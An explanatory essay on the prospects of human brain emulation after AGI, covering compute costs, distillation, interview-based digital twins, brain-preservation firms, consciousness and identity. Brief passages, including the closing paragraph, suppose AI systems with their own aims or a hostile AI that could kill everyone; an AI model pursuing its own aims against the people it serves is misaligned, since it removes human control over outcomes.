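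A donor's brain tissue starts to deteriorate soon after blood stops flowing, so technicians would have to preserve it quickly. A terminally ill donor could arrange for a team to be nearby. Scanning a healthy volunteer would mean killing them, which ordinary consent does not make legal.

Lawmakers might also decide to protect the emulations. If a faulty human emulation could suffer, engineers might need permission to run it while they looked for the fault. Each round of repairs would then take longer, and a team could not freely make thousands of slightly different versions to see which worked best.

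AI could prepare all the applications in minutes, but somebody would still have to approve them. DeBardeleben argues that authority and public legitimacy have to come from institutions, however good the reasoning behind a proposal. Institutions can act quickly when they have a strong reason, as regulators did with covid vaccines. How long they would take to decide on human emulation depends largely on how much people still wanted it.

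## The view that AI would leave emulation without a purpose

Supporters of emulation used to expect it to have enormous economic value. According to *Everything and More*, a paper on emulation's prospects, people have proposed it as the most promising way to create human-level AI, and even superintelligence. Hanson thought emulation might transform the economy.

If AGI comes first, most of this value disappears. AI capable enough to finish a human emulation could also do the work people had hoped to give to emulations, and do it more cheaply. The essay that provides the April 2026 schedule makes this argument in detail. Its author estimates that running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour and doubts that emulations would ever compete with AI for intellectual work.

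Economists sometimes reply to this kind of worry that even if machines are better at everything, people can earn a living by specialising in tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. This argument works partly because nobody can run AI on a human brain. An emulation, however, would take up chips that could run AI instead, so its work would have to be worth more than the work of all the AI those chips could run.

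### What an hour of emulation would cost

The author starts from the more detailed of two human brain models in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. This model divides each neuron into five compartments and includes synapses whose strength varies over a few seconds. Updating the whole model 10,000 times a second would take about 14 quintillion operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do 67 trillion operations of the right kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory at each update would raise the total to between 400,000 and a million chips.

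Almost all of that work would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so at nearly every update, no new signal would have arrived. Software could instead update each synapse only when a signal reached it, calculating in one step how far the synapse's state had faded since the last update. The author expects this event-driven method to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Storing numbers at half the usual precision would double the speed again.

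About 5,000 H100s could then do the arithmetic, but they would not have enough memory to store the emulation. The state of each synapse has to stay in memory even when the synapse is idle. It includes the synapse's strength, the neurons it joins and a record of recent activity that the plasticity rules need. At about 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses would take up 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 40,000 of them. The author's lower figures assume that engineers could harmlessly delete the weakest synapses. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour.

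| Synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The emulation could run at up to about five times natural speed. Each step would cover 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip would have to finish its share of one step before any chip could start the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic. At five times natural speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times natural speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. Adding chips would help up to a point, at a higher price. But at a hundred times natural speed, a step would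 last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

### How reliable the figure is

Zanichelli and colleagues similarly think this model would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100s. They are much less confident that the model is detailed enough. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the requirement is still radically uncertain.

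Several of the author's assumptions look optimistic. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing its weakest synapses, and weak synapses might be needed for later learning. Schons's higher synapse counts would raise the central estimate from 20,000 chips to between 31,000 and 61,000. If neurons needed 200 compartments instead of five, their arithmetic alone would take about 90,000 H100s at natural speed. The author includes long-term plasticity, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of both their models, but neither estimate covers hormones or non-neuronal cells.

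Existing simulations are also far less efficient than this. At $2 per processor-hour, an hour of simulated time in the Fudan University model would cost about $3.4 million, even though that model is much simpler. Futurism reports that another team has shown the JUPITER supercomputer could run a simplified network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has.

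More detailed models are much smaller. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes one with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has at least 6,500 times as many synapses. The model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that has 158,976 nodes, according to the Allen Institute.

An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would therefore need much better software than exists today. AI could probably write it, and newer chips would help too. The Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,000 chips could hold two petabytes. But each chip would have to handle more neurons, so the emulation might run at only about twice natural speed unless the chips were also faster.

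### Competing with people and with AI

The author compares the emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At one to five times natural speed, $40,000 buys one to five hours of an emulated person's work. Each hour therefore costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the professional's rate. Using the cheapest and most expensive cases in the table widens the range to 20–400 times.

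This still leaves out the cost of sleep. Employers don't pay staff to sleep, but an emulation would need its chips all night if it had to sleep to store memories properly. If it worked for 8 hours in every 24, each working hour would cost as much as three hours of computing. Its operators could avoid the expense by restarting a rested copy every morning, but the copy wouldn't remember the day before.

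AI is cheaper still. The 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips each. In another of the author's comparisons, AI writes a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on it at natural speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts only the memo's words, and today's models often reason at length before they answer. Even if the AI generated a hundred times as much text along the way, though, the memo would cost less than $10.

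The supply of chips would also keep the number of emulations small. The world is forecast to have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That would be enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else, and for 20 if emulations got 1% of them.

Cheaper hardware would help emulations compete with people. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 and find that memory grew about 540-fold, doubling roughly every two years. If the price of an emulated hour halved at that rate, it would reach $200 in 11 to 15 years.

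AI would also become cheaper over the same period, probably faster than emulation would. Between the same two supercomputers, processing power grew about 42,400-fold, while memory, which an emulation needs most, grew far less. AI models need a lot of memory too, but their developers can redesign them to suit whatever hardware is cheap. An emulation has to keep the brain's design, including the parts that control digestion and balance.

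Emulations would be cheaper than AI only if AI stopped improving at about the point where it became good enough to help build them. The author thinks this is unlikely, and it does seem an odd place for progress to stop. Cheap emulations might still find work with customers who specifically wanted a human mind, but they would have to compete with living people for it.

### Shrinking an emulation

Engineers might avoid these costs through distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate a larger system. AI companies already use this to make cheaper versions of their models. Here, the small network would learn to respond as the emulation does.

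The saving could be very large. The author cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's useful work, several hundred times fewer than the emulation would need. One H100 can do about that many when running an ordinary neural network, which, unlike a brain simulation, can use the parts of the chip that specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. In the best case, then, a distilled person might run for a few dollars an hour, far less than the professional costs. But squeezing two petabytes into one H100's memory would mean discarding all but one part in 25,000. A lifetime of memories seems very unlikely to survive this intact, although much of the original data might be redundant.

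The resources needed to train the small network would depend on what it could learn from. If engineers could divide the brain into regions and train a replacement for each on its recorded activity, the emulation would supply an enormous amount of data every second. Otherwise, the network might have to learn from speech and behaviour, which carry far less information.

The author guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost. Long-term fidelity is more doubtful, because the network would also have to learn how the person's beliefs, habits and memories change over months or years. To provide examples, the full emulation would have to live through those years. At five times natural speed, one year would take 73 days and cost about $70 million, and it would show only how the person changed in one set of circumstances. This would also mean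 putting an emulated person through years of experience just to produce training data.

Small errors would also accumulate. If a distilled person had a 1% chance each day of a lasting change that the original would not have undergone, the chance of at least one such change within a year would be 97%. Frequent comparison with the full emulation could catch some of these changes, but the engineers would have to keep paying to run it. A network trained only on behaviour would also be a simulation, not an emulation, in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

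None of this would matter much for routine intellectual work, but an employer who needed only that would have no reason to emulate a person.

### Uses that depend on a human mind

Some people want to use emulations to make the arrival of advanced AI safer. The author considers three such uses and rejects them all.

One proposed use is to copy people whom others trust and have the copies work on AI safety or supervise AI. The author objects that the copies would arrive too late, run only a few times faster than the originals, and cost far more than either living experts or AI. Cost seems the weakest of these objections. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, so 30 would cost roughly $10 billion, which a government might well pay in an emergency. The delay is harder to overcome, because the emergency could be over before the first copy was ready.

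The copies might also not be trustworthy. Small biochemical changes can alter a person's judgement, so the author fears that an imperfect emulation might be effectively drunk or insane. The author adds that developers can see much more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and will have tested the AI more thoroughly. But software could record every neuron in an emulation, so AI wouldn't automatically have the same advantage over emulated people. People also have much more experience judging other humans than judging AI, but that experience comes from people in ordinary circumstances, whereas an emulation would have lost its body and might hold unusual power. Thirty copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, so they would be poor at checking each other.

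A more ambitious idea is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent, in the hope that the resulting superintelligence would keep its human values. Developers would have to hold back from improving ordinary AI in the meantime, even though it would be more capable and easier to improve than the emulation. Drugs and genetic variants can already affect personality, and making a mind far more intelligent is a much bigger change. Engineers who didn't understand the brain could make many slightly altered copies and keep the cleverest, but this would do nothing to preserve kindness or honesty.

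Researchers could also study an emulation to learn what humans value, then use the results to guide AI. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related hope, that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align with human values. The author replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview or test living people without killing them. One emulation would also represent only one person. Its main advantage is that researchers could put the same mind through the same decision many times with different information, and see which facts changed its conclusion. No experiment on living people could do this as well, because their memories of earlier trials affect later ones. The experiment might be unethical, however, and large groups of volunteers could answer many of the same questions.

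Given these replies, emulation may still have some uses in AI safety, but all of them require enough time. If governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI for several years, trusted emulations could be worth their cost. The author accepts this and uses it to estimate the value of early funding.

### What $100 million would buy

The author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first human emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. To calculate this, the author takes the schedule's estimates of how much time the whole field's research would save and assigns the extra $100 million a share in proportion to spending. For example, if AGI were ten years away, the field would spend about $600 million in the meantime and save two months. The extra money would be about 15% of the new total, so its share would be 0.3 months.

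| Time until AGI | Other spending | Months saved by the field | Share due to the $100 million | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 3% | 0.1 |

Finishing an emulation nine days early would matter only if a pause in AI development was about to collapse. Suppose the emulation takes *T* months to build and the pause has the same chance of collapsing every month. Finishing Δ months early helps if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months. The chance of this is greatest when the pause lasts *T* months on average, and is then about Δ/(*eT*), where *e* is roughly 2.72. For nine days (Δ = 0.3) and a build time of 12 months, the chance is 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3%, because the pause probably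 wouldn't have the average length that makes the chance greatest.

The author then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, and a 10% chance that countries could agree on a pause if so. The author also assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying all the estimates together gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million. The author concludes that this is probably not cost-effective, but that the first $10 million might be, because it would do about five times as much good per dollar.

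All these inputs are guesses, and the most questionable is the estimate of months saved, which depends on the author's doubt that researchers could learn much about plasticity before AGI. If early experiments succeeded and the $100 million saved six weeks instead of nine days, it would be as cost-effective as the author's first $10 million. That seems far-fetched if AGI is three years away, since a new laboratory would barely have started work, but not if AGI is ten years away.

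The estimate does not support the fear that emulation research would dangerously speed up AI. The author puts neuroscience's share of AI progress at about 3% and expects spending $100 million to bring AGI forward by roughly a day. The estimate includes only benefits to AI safety and leaves out the value of that spending to people who hope to survive as emulations.

### Copies made from interviews

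For some purposes, a language model that imitates a person might be good enough, and it could exist long before an emulation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this can work. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys, about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer other questions as each person would. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the material.

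On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing from demographics and people's own consistency, which is impressive for material that takes a few hours to collect. But a conventional statistical model with no language ability scored 72.6% after training on demographics and survey answers, including other people's answers to the target questions. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from correlations among opinions, and accuracy of that kind is little evidence of whether the copy thinks like the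 original.

The copies were also better at predicting what people said than what they did. In games where the participants could win real money, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions. The copies behaved too rationally, choosing the highest-paying option more often than people did.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gains. The researchers built copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared each copy with the real person in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the copies scored 0.748. Models given only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation between the copies' answers and the people's own was only 0.20, so the copies were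 poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others.

Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, but the topics probably mattered more. People who have talked for two hours about family, politics and religion have revealed a lot about their other opinions on those topics, but their answers to a personality test may reveal little about how they would judge a hiring algorithm. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models in its tests of personality prediction had low average errors because they predicted that people were close to typical. A copy made this way would be least accurate for unusual people.

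More data would help. A two-hour interview produces about 6,500 words, and someone who recorded their conversations for years could supply thousands of times as much. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues tested copies only on questionnaires and set tasks. They did not test whether a copy could convince close friends in live conversation, or whether it would change over the years as the person did.

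A copy of a person built from interviews could replace emulation for market research, or for asking how a founder would have answered a routine question, at a tiny fraction of the cost. It would still fail a test of the person's private memories, which a personal emulation would also face.

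## The view that people would want emulation anyway

The price of emulated labour would deter employers, but many people want emulation for reasons that have little to do with work. Some hope to survive death, and others want to keep up with AI or live as software. A smaller group wants human minds to work out what humanity should value, and some researchers want a brain they can experiment on. AI could help with all of these aims, though it might offer easier ways to achieve some of them.

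### Surviving death

Several organisations store people's brains or whole bodies in the hope that later technology will revive them. *Services*, the price list of the Oregon nonprofit Sparks Brain Preservation, promises only "a potential chance at revival". In *Less Dead* (2026), Aurelia Song of Nectome goes further, describing the natural lifespan as a prison "confining us to a tiny sliver of the universe's grand history" and hoping that preservation will become a worldwide tradition. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that society would benefit too, because civilisation advances by preserving its collective memory and 57 million unique minds die every year.

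Most of the figures below come from *Nectome All That I Know* (2026), an essay by a customer of Alcor and Nectome whom Nectome later hired to write about preservation.

| Provider | Main method | Price per person | People preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | Antifreeze and deep cold | $80,000 (head) or $200,000 (body) | About 250 |
| Cryonics Institute | Antifreeze and deep cold | $28,000 | About 250 |
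| Tomorrow Bio | Antifreeze and deep cold | About $220,000 | Over 20 |
| Sparks | Chemical fixation | $45,000 (brain) | 21 |
| Nectome | Chemical fixation and antifreeze | $250,000 | None by April 2026 |

Many more people have signed up. Alcor has passed 1,500 members, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. Tomorrow Bio had about 700 in November 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that its typical customer was healthy, aged 30 to 40 and worked in technology. The American Biostasis Foundation now says it has over 1,000 members. Most of these people will not need the service for decades. For now, the field preserves fewer than 50 people a year, less than one in a million of those who die.

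Song expects impressive uploads within a decade and thinks 0.1% to 1% of people would then seriously consider preservation. If 0.1% of those who die each year chose it, there would be about 57,000 preservations a year, over a thousand times the current number. *Nectome All That I Know* calls her hopes for growth wildly over-optimistic, although its author bought two of the company's discount cards.

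Investors have shown little interest so far. According to the same essay, Nectome had about $750,000 at the start of 2026 and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year. Tomorrow Bio looked more secure in May 2025, when it told Tech.eu it had enough money for 30 to 40 months. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* describes a growing field that still has too little financial and popular support. Bad publicity has also hurt the field. Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that the university's Media Lab dropped Nectome after an article about how the company promoted its technology.

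These figures also overstate the demand for emulation, because many customers of traditional cryonics presumably hope that doctors will one day repair their bodies. Chemical fixation makes that much harder because it locks a cell's molecules together. Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, says that reviving a fixed body biologically would probably take nanotechnology. Emulation is the more obvious way to revive someone after fixation, so anyone who pays for fixation is in effect betting on emulation. Almost everyone in storage so far has chosen traditional cryonics instead.

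### Whether a preserved brain would be good enough

Song bases her case on a surgical technique in which doctors cool a patient to about 16°C and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity ceases, yet patients wake with their long-term memories. Those memories must therefore depend on physical structure, and experiments that erase a memory by resetting particular synapses suggest that much of this structure lies in the synapses. This is a good reason to think an inactive brain can hold a person's memories, but it doesn't show that fixation keeps every detail an emulation would need.

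Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors in a related survey typically put the chance of ever reviving a patient whose brain was preserved this well at 25%.

Both figures assume that preservation goes well, which it often doesn't. Once blood stops flowing, the brain's smallest vessels soon become blocked, and preservatives can no longer reach all the tissue. *Nectome All That I Know* estimates that most cryonics clients wait more than a day for preservation. Nectome says preservation must start within 12 minutes, so the company accepts only people who schedule their deaths under assisted-dying laws. One reader of *Less Dead* noted that the supporting study covered only five pigs, and that the first two attempts failed. In mid-2026, Nectome was still waiting for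 the Brain Preservation Foundation to certify its method for humans.

### What AI would change for preserved people

*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, which Nectome paid for, suggests that AI could allow preserved people to be revived closer to 2050 than 2350 if it goes well, though they would die with everyone else if AI kills everyone. The essay also argues that preservation could make people less anxious to build superintelligence quickly, since they would have another way to save those who are dying now.

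AI could also cure the diseases that make people want preservation. The Metaculus forecasts published by will_aldred gave radical life extension a 65% chance of arriving within five years of AGI, and uploading a 1% chance. Some supporters of preservation instead expect AI to find it easier to upload a well-preserved brain than to reverse ageing in a living body. If the forecasters are right, most people who live to see AGI will have a treatment that leaves their brains intact, and few of them will choose to have their brains sliced for uploading.

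Life extension would do nothing for people who had already died. It also wouldn't prevent every fatal accident, so someone who might live for centuries could still want a backup. Life extension would therefore weaken the survival motive but not remove it, and the motive would be strongest for people already in storage and their families.

Those people cannot pay for an emulation. For each client, Nectome plans to invest about 100 times the annual cost of storage, an amount the customer essay estimates at $30,000. If that grew by 4% a year after expenses, it would reach about $210,000 in 50 years. The lowest estimate for the first human scan is about $4 billion, or 19,000 times as much. Later scans would be cheaper, but somebody else would have to pay for the first ones.

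Preserved people can also wait. The scan would destroy the original brain, so a cautious client would want the method to work on many others first. Nectome plans to ask clients whether they want to be early adopters, and whether they would accept uploading if doctors could not yet revive them biologically. The wish to survive is therefore a reason to finish emulation eventually, but a weak reason to hurry once a brain is safely stored.

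### Keeping up with AI and living as software

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) writes that people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of machines. They might replace the brain a piece at a time, or scan it and then enhance the copy. This reason for wanting emulation grows stronger as AI improves. Andregg of Eon Systems makes a similar case for his company's work.

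An emulation would need extensive changes to compete with AI. A faithful copy running at five times natural speed would still be far slower than AI, and it would have the same working memory as the person it came from. A government that used only faithful emulations might lose to one willing to build minds with a much larger working memory and few human traits. A person who changed enough to keep up might no longer have the character they had wanted to preserve.

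People could also extend their brains without replacing them. The NESS (2025) describes a hypothetical computer that works like a third hemisphere, connected so closely to the other two that all three feel like one mind. It would become part of its owner over many years. This would avoid a destructive scan, though the biological hemispheres would still think at their old speed.

Others are attracted to life as software for its own sake, whether or not emulations would be better than AI at anything. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* points out that an emulation could travel as data at the speed of light, and Karnofsky's digital people could copy themselves and live in virtual worlds.

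A related Metaculus question asks how many digital people there will be five years after AGI, if there are any. The median of 35 forecasts is 375,000, with a range from 659 to 377 million. This is compatible with the 1% forecast for uploading, because the question applies only if digital people exist. Creating the first one is the hard part, and software is easy to copy. On the April 2026 schedule's figures, 375,000 emulations would need nearly 200 times as many chips as the world is expected to have at the end of 2026. The forecasters must expect emulations that need far fewer chips, enormous growth in computing, or simpler digital people. Because the range is so wide, the median is weak evidence about demand.

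### Having human minds decide what matters

Some people who work on AI safety think a person's values may be almost as complicated as their whole mind. If so, nobody could write them down completely, and a simplified model would get some of them wrong. The surest way to learn what someone would want after long reflection would be to let their own mind do the reflecting. An emulation would have time to do this, and could continue after the original person died.

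Supporters add that emulation is a rare case where a powerful mind would have a natural reason to care about a weaker one. Most people would not want to harm the person they had been the day before, even if they now had far more power. Some supporters would train AI to imitate one person more and more closely instead of starting with a brain scan, although the result might be only a simulation.

Critics doubt that the copy would stay loyal. People's values change over ten years of ordinary life, and a copy that lived faster or gained great power could change sooner. Its operators could emulate many people so that the copies kept each other in check, but the operators would have to choose whom to copy. If they picked people who were good at philosophy, the group would probably have a much higher proportion of atheists than the general population, and many believers would reject the results.

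A deeper disagreement, which philosophers are unlikely to settle soon, is about what values are. There may be a correct way to turn vague and conflicting feelings into consistent preferences. If so, AI might discover it, while a particular emulated person might never do so. If not, each person has to make up their own mind, and the case for emulation is much stronger.

This motive also applies only if people put off their largest decisions until emulations are ready. If a superintelligence had already settled how to use most of the world's resources, the emulations' reflection would have little effect, however long it lasted.

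### Science and medicine

Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share human values, but is less sure of that now because AI is advancing so quickly. Schons sees more promise in using emulation as a scientific instrument. Researchers could study the computational solutions evolution has found, try some mental health experiments before involving patients, and test ideas about how firing neurons produce personality and consciousness.

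A generic emulation would be enough for all of these uses, and often a mouse emulation would be too. An emulation's great advantage is control, since researchers could rerun an experiment from the same starting state with only one type of synapse changed. Even a very capable AI might want such a tool, just as engineers who understand aerodynamics still simulate aircraft.

Brain research might not require emulating the whole brain, though. To understand a sleep disorder, AI could model the circuits that control sleep and ignore most of the cortex. Complete emulations would be most useful for studying drugs and diseases that affect many regions at once, and for studying consciousness, where nobody knows which parts of the brain matter.

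The scientific motive also conflicts with the survival motive. People who want to live on as emulations need those emulations to be conscious, but scientists who want to induce depression in an emulation a thousand times would much prefer that it not be conscious.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Chalmers divides theories of consciousness into two main kinds. On biological theories, only living systems can be conscious, so an upload would have no experiences. On functionalist theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other, whatever they are made of. He thinks functionalism is closer to the truth, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness, just as nobody can explain how a computer would.

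His main argument uses an imaginary operation. Tiny machines replace a person's neurons one at a time, and each replacement responds to every input exactly as the original did. The person's behaviour therefore stays the same throughout. There are three possibilities:

- Consciousness disappears suddenly. A single neuron, or some part of one, would then make the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems very unlikely.
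- Consciousness fades. At some stage the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that somebody whose mind otherwise worked normally could be so wrong about their own experience.
- Consciousness remains. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too.

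The argument is persuasive for perfect replacements, but a real emulation would be an approximation. If its makers had deleted weak synapses or left out hormones, it would not respond exactly as the brain did, and the argument would not directly apply. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology could also accept one of the strange outcomes, since no instrument can detect consciousness and rule those outcomes out.

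Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally. Slicing and scanning would not give them that gradual introduction, since the first emulation they met might be of someone they knew who had already died.

### Whether it would be the same person

Even a conscious copy might be someone else. Chalmers compares it to a perfect twin, who could have exactly the same experiences as he does without being him. If someone killed Chalmers, he would not survive through the twin.

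He then imagines a harmless scan that produces a digital copy of a man called Dave. Dave is still sitting in the room, so the natural conclusion is that the copy is not Dave. If the copy isn't Dave while his brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn it into him. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a replacement.

A defender of uploading can reply that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. That is the biological Dave if he is still alive, and otherwise the copy. Oddly, Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to a different body. Another reply is that the original and the copy are both Dave, even after a harmless scan. People who think survival depends on memory and other psychological links tend to be optimistic about uploading, while those who think it requires the same living brain are not. Chalmers leans towards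 optimism but says he would hesitate before having a destructive scan.

How much this matters depends on the alternative. A healthy person would be risking decades of life, or perhaps centuries with life extension. Someone whose brain was already in storage would risk only losing the chance of a better method later. Relatives might also want the copy whether or not it was the same person. Nectome lets customers transfer a preservation to somebody else, so its buyers include people thinking mainly of a parent or spouse.

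### Who would decide

Assisted-dying laws allow something close to a planned scan, but only for people who are about to die anyway. In Oregon, two doctors must agree that a patient has less than six months to live. The patient normally asks twice, at least 15 days apart, makes a written request, and then takes the drugs without help. Nectome's staff would have to wait in another room until a nurse declared the patient dead, perhaps 50 minutes later.

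Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports ethicists' concern that combining assisted dying with a commercial service could test the law's intent and make consent less certain. The concern seems reasonable. *Nectome All That I Know* advises seriously ill readers to seek out pessimistic doctors, arguing that most doctors overestimate how long patients will live, and a company that needs its clients to die at a planned time has an obvious interest in that advice.

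The emulation's legal status would be a harder question. Chalmers thinks it natural that a digital copy would have some rights but no claim to a living original's possessions. If the original had died, the heirs might already have spent the money. Song hopes for a separate legal category that would protect preserved people before anyone revived them. Without legal protection, whoever owned the computers could copy an emulation, delete it or mistreat it in secret, and the emulation would have little power to resist.

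As a safeguard, Nectome offers to cremate preserved clients if the world changes in a way they have said they could not accept. Song thinks this reduces the danger to roughly what living people face. It would work only if somebody carried out the instruction in time, which war or a hostile AI could make difficult. Once an emulation existed, burning the brain would not delete the emulation or its copies.

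If AI systems decided what research to do, whether they finished emulation would depend on whose wishes they followed. AI that served people would presumably finish it if enough of them asked, even if it had no use for the result. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* suggests that AI with its own aims might still keep preserved brains, either as a record of its history or to trade with an alien civilisation that cared about humans. The second idea is extremely speculative, but storage would cost very little. The customer essay estimates the electricity at about $10 a year per body in a cold climate. Reviving anyone would cost vastly more, and an AI that wanted only a historical record could read a brain without ever running an emulation of it.
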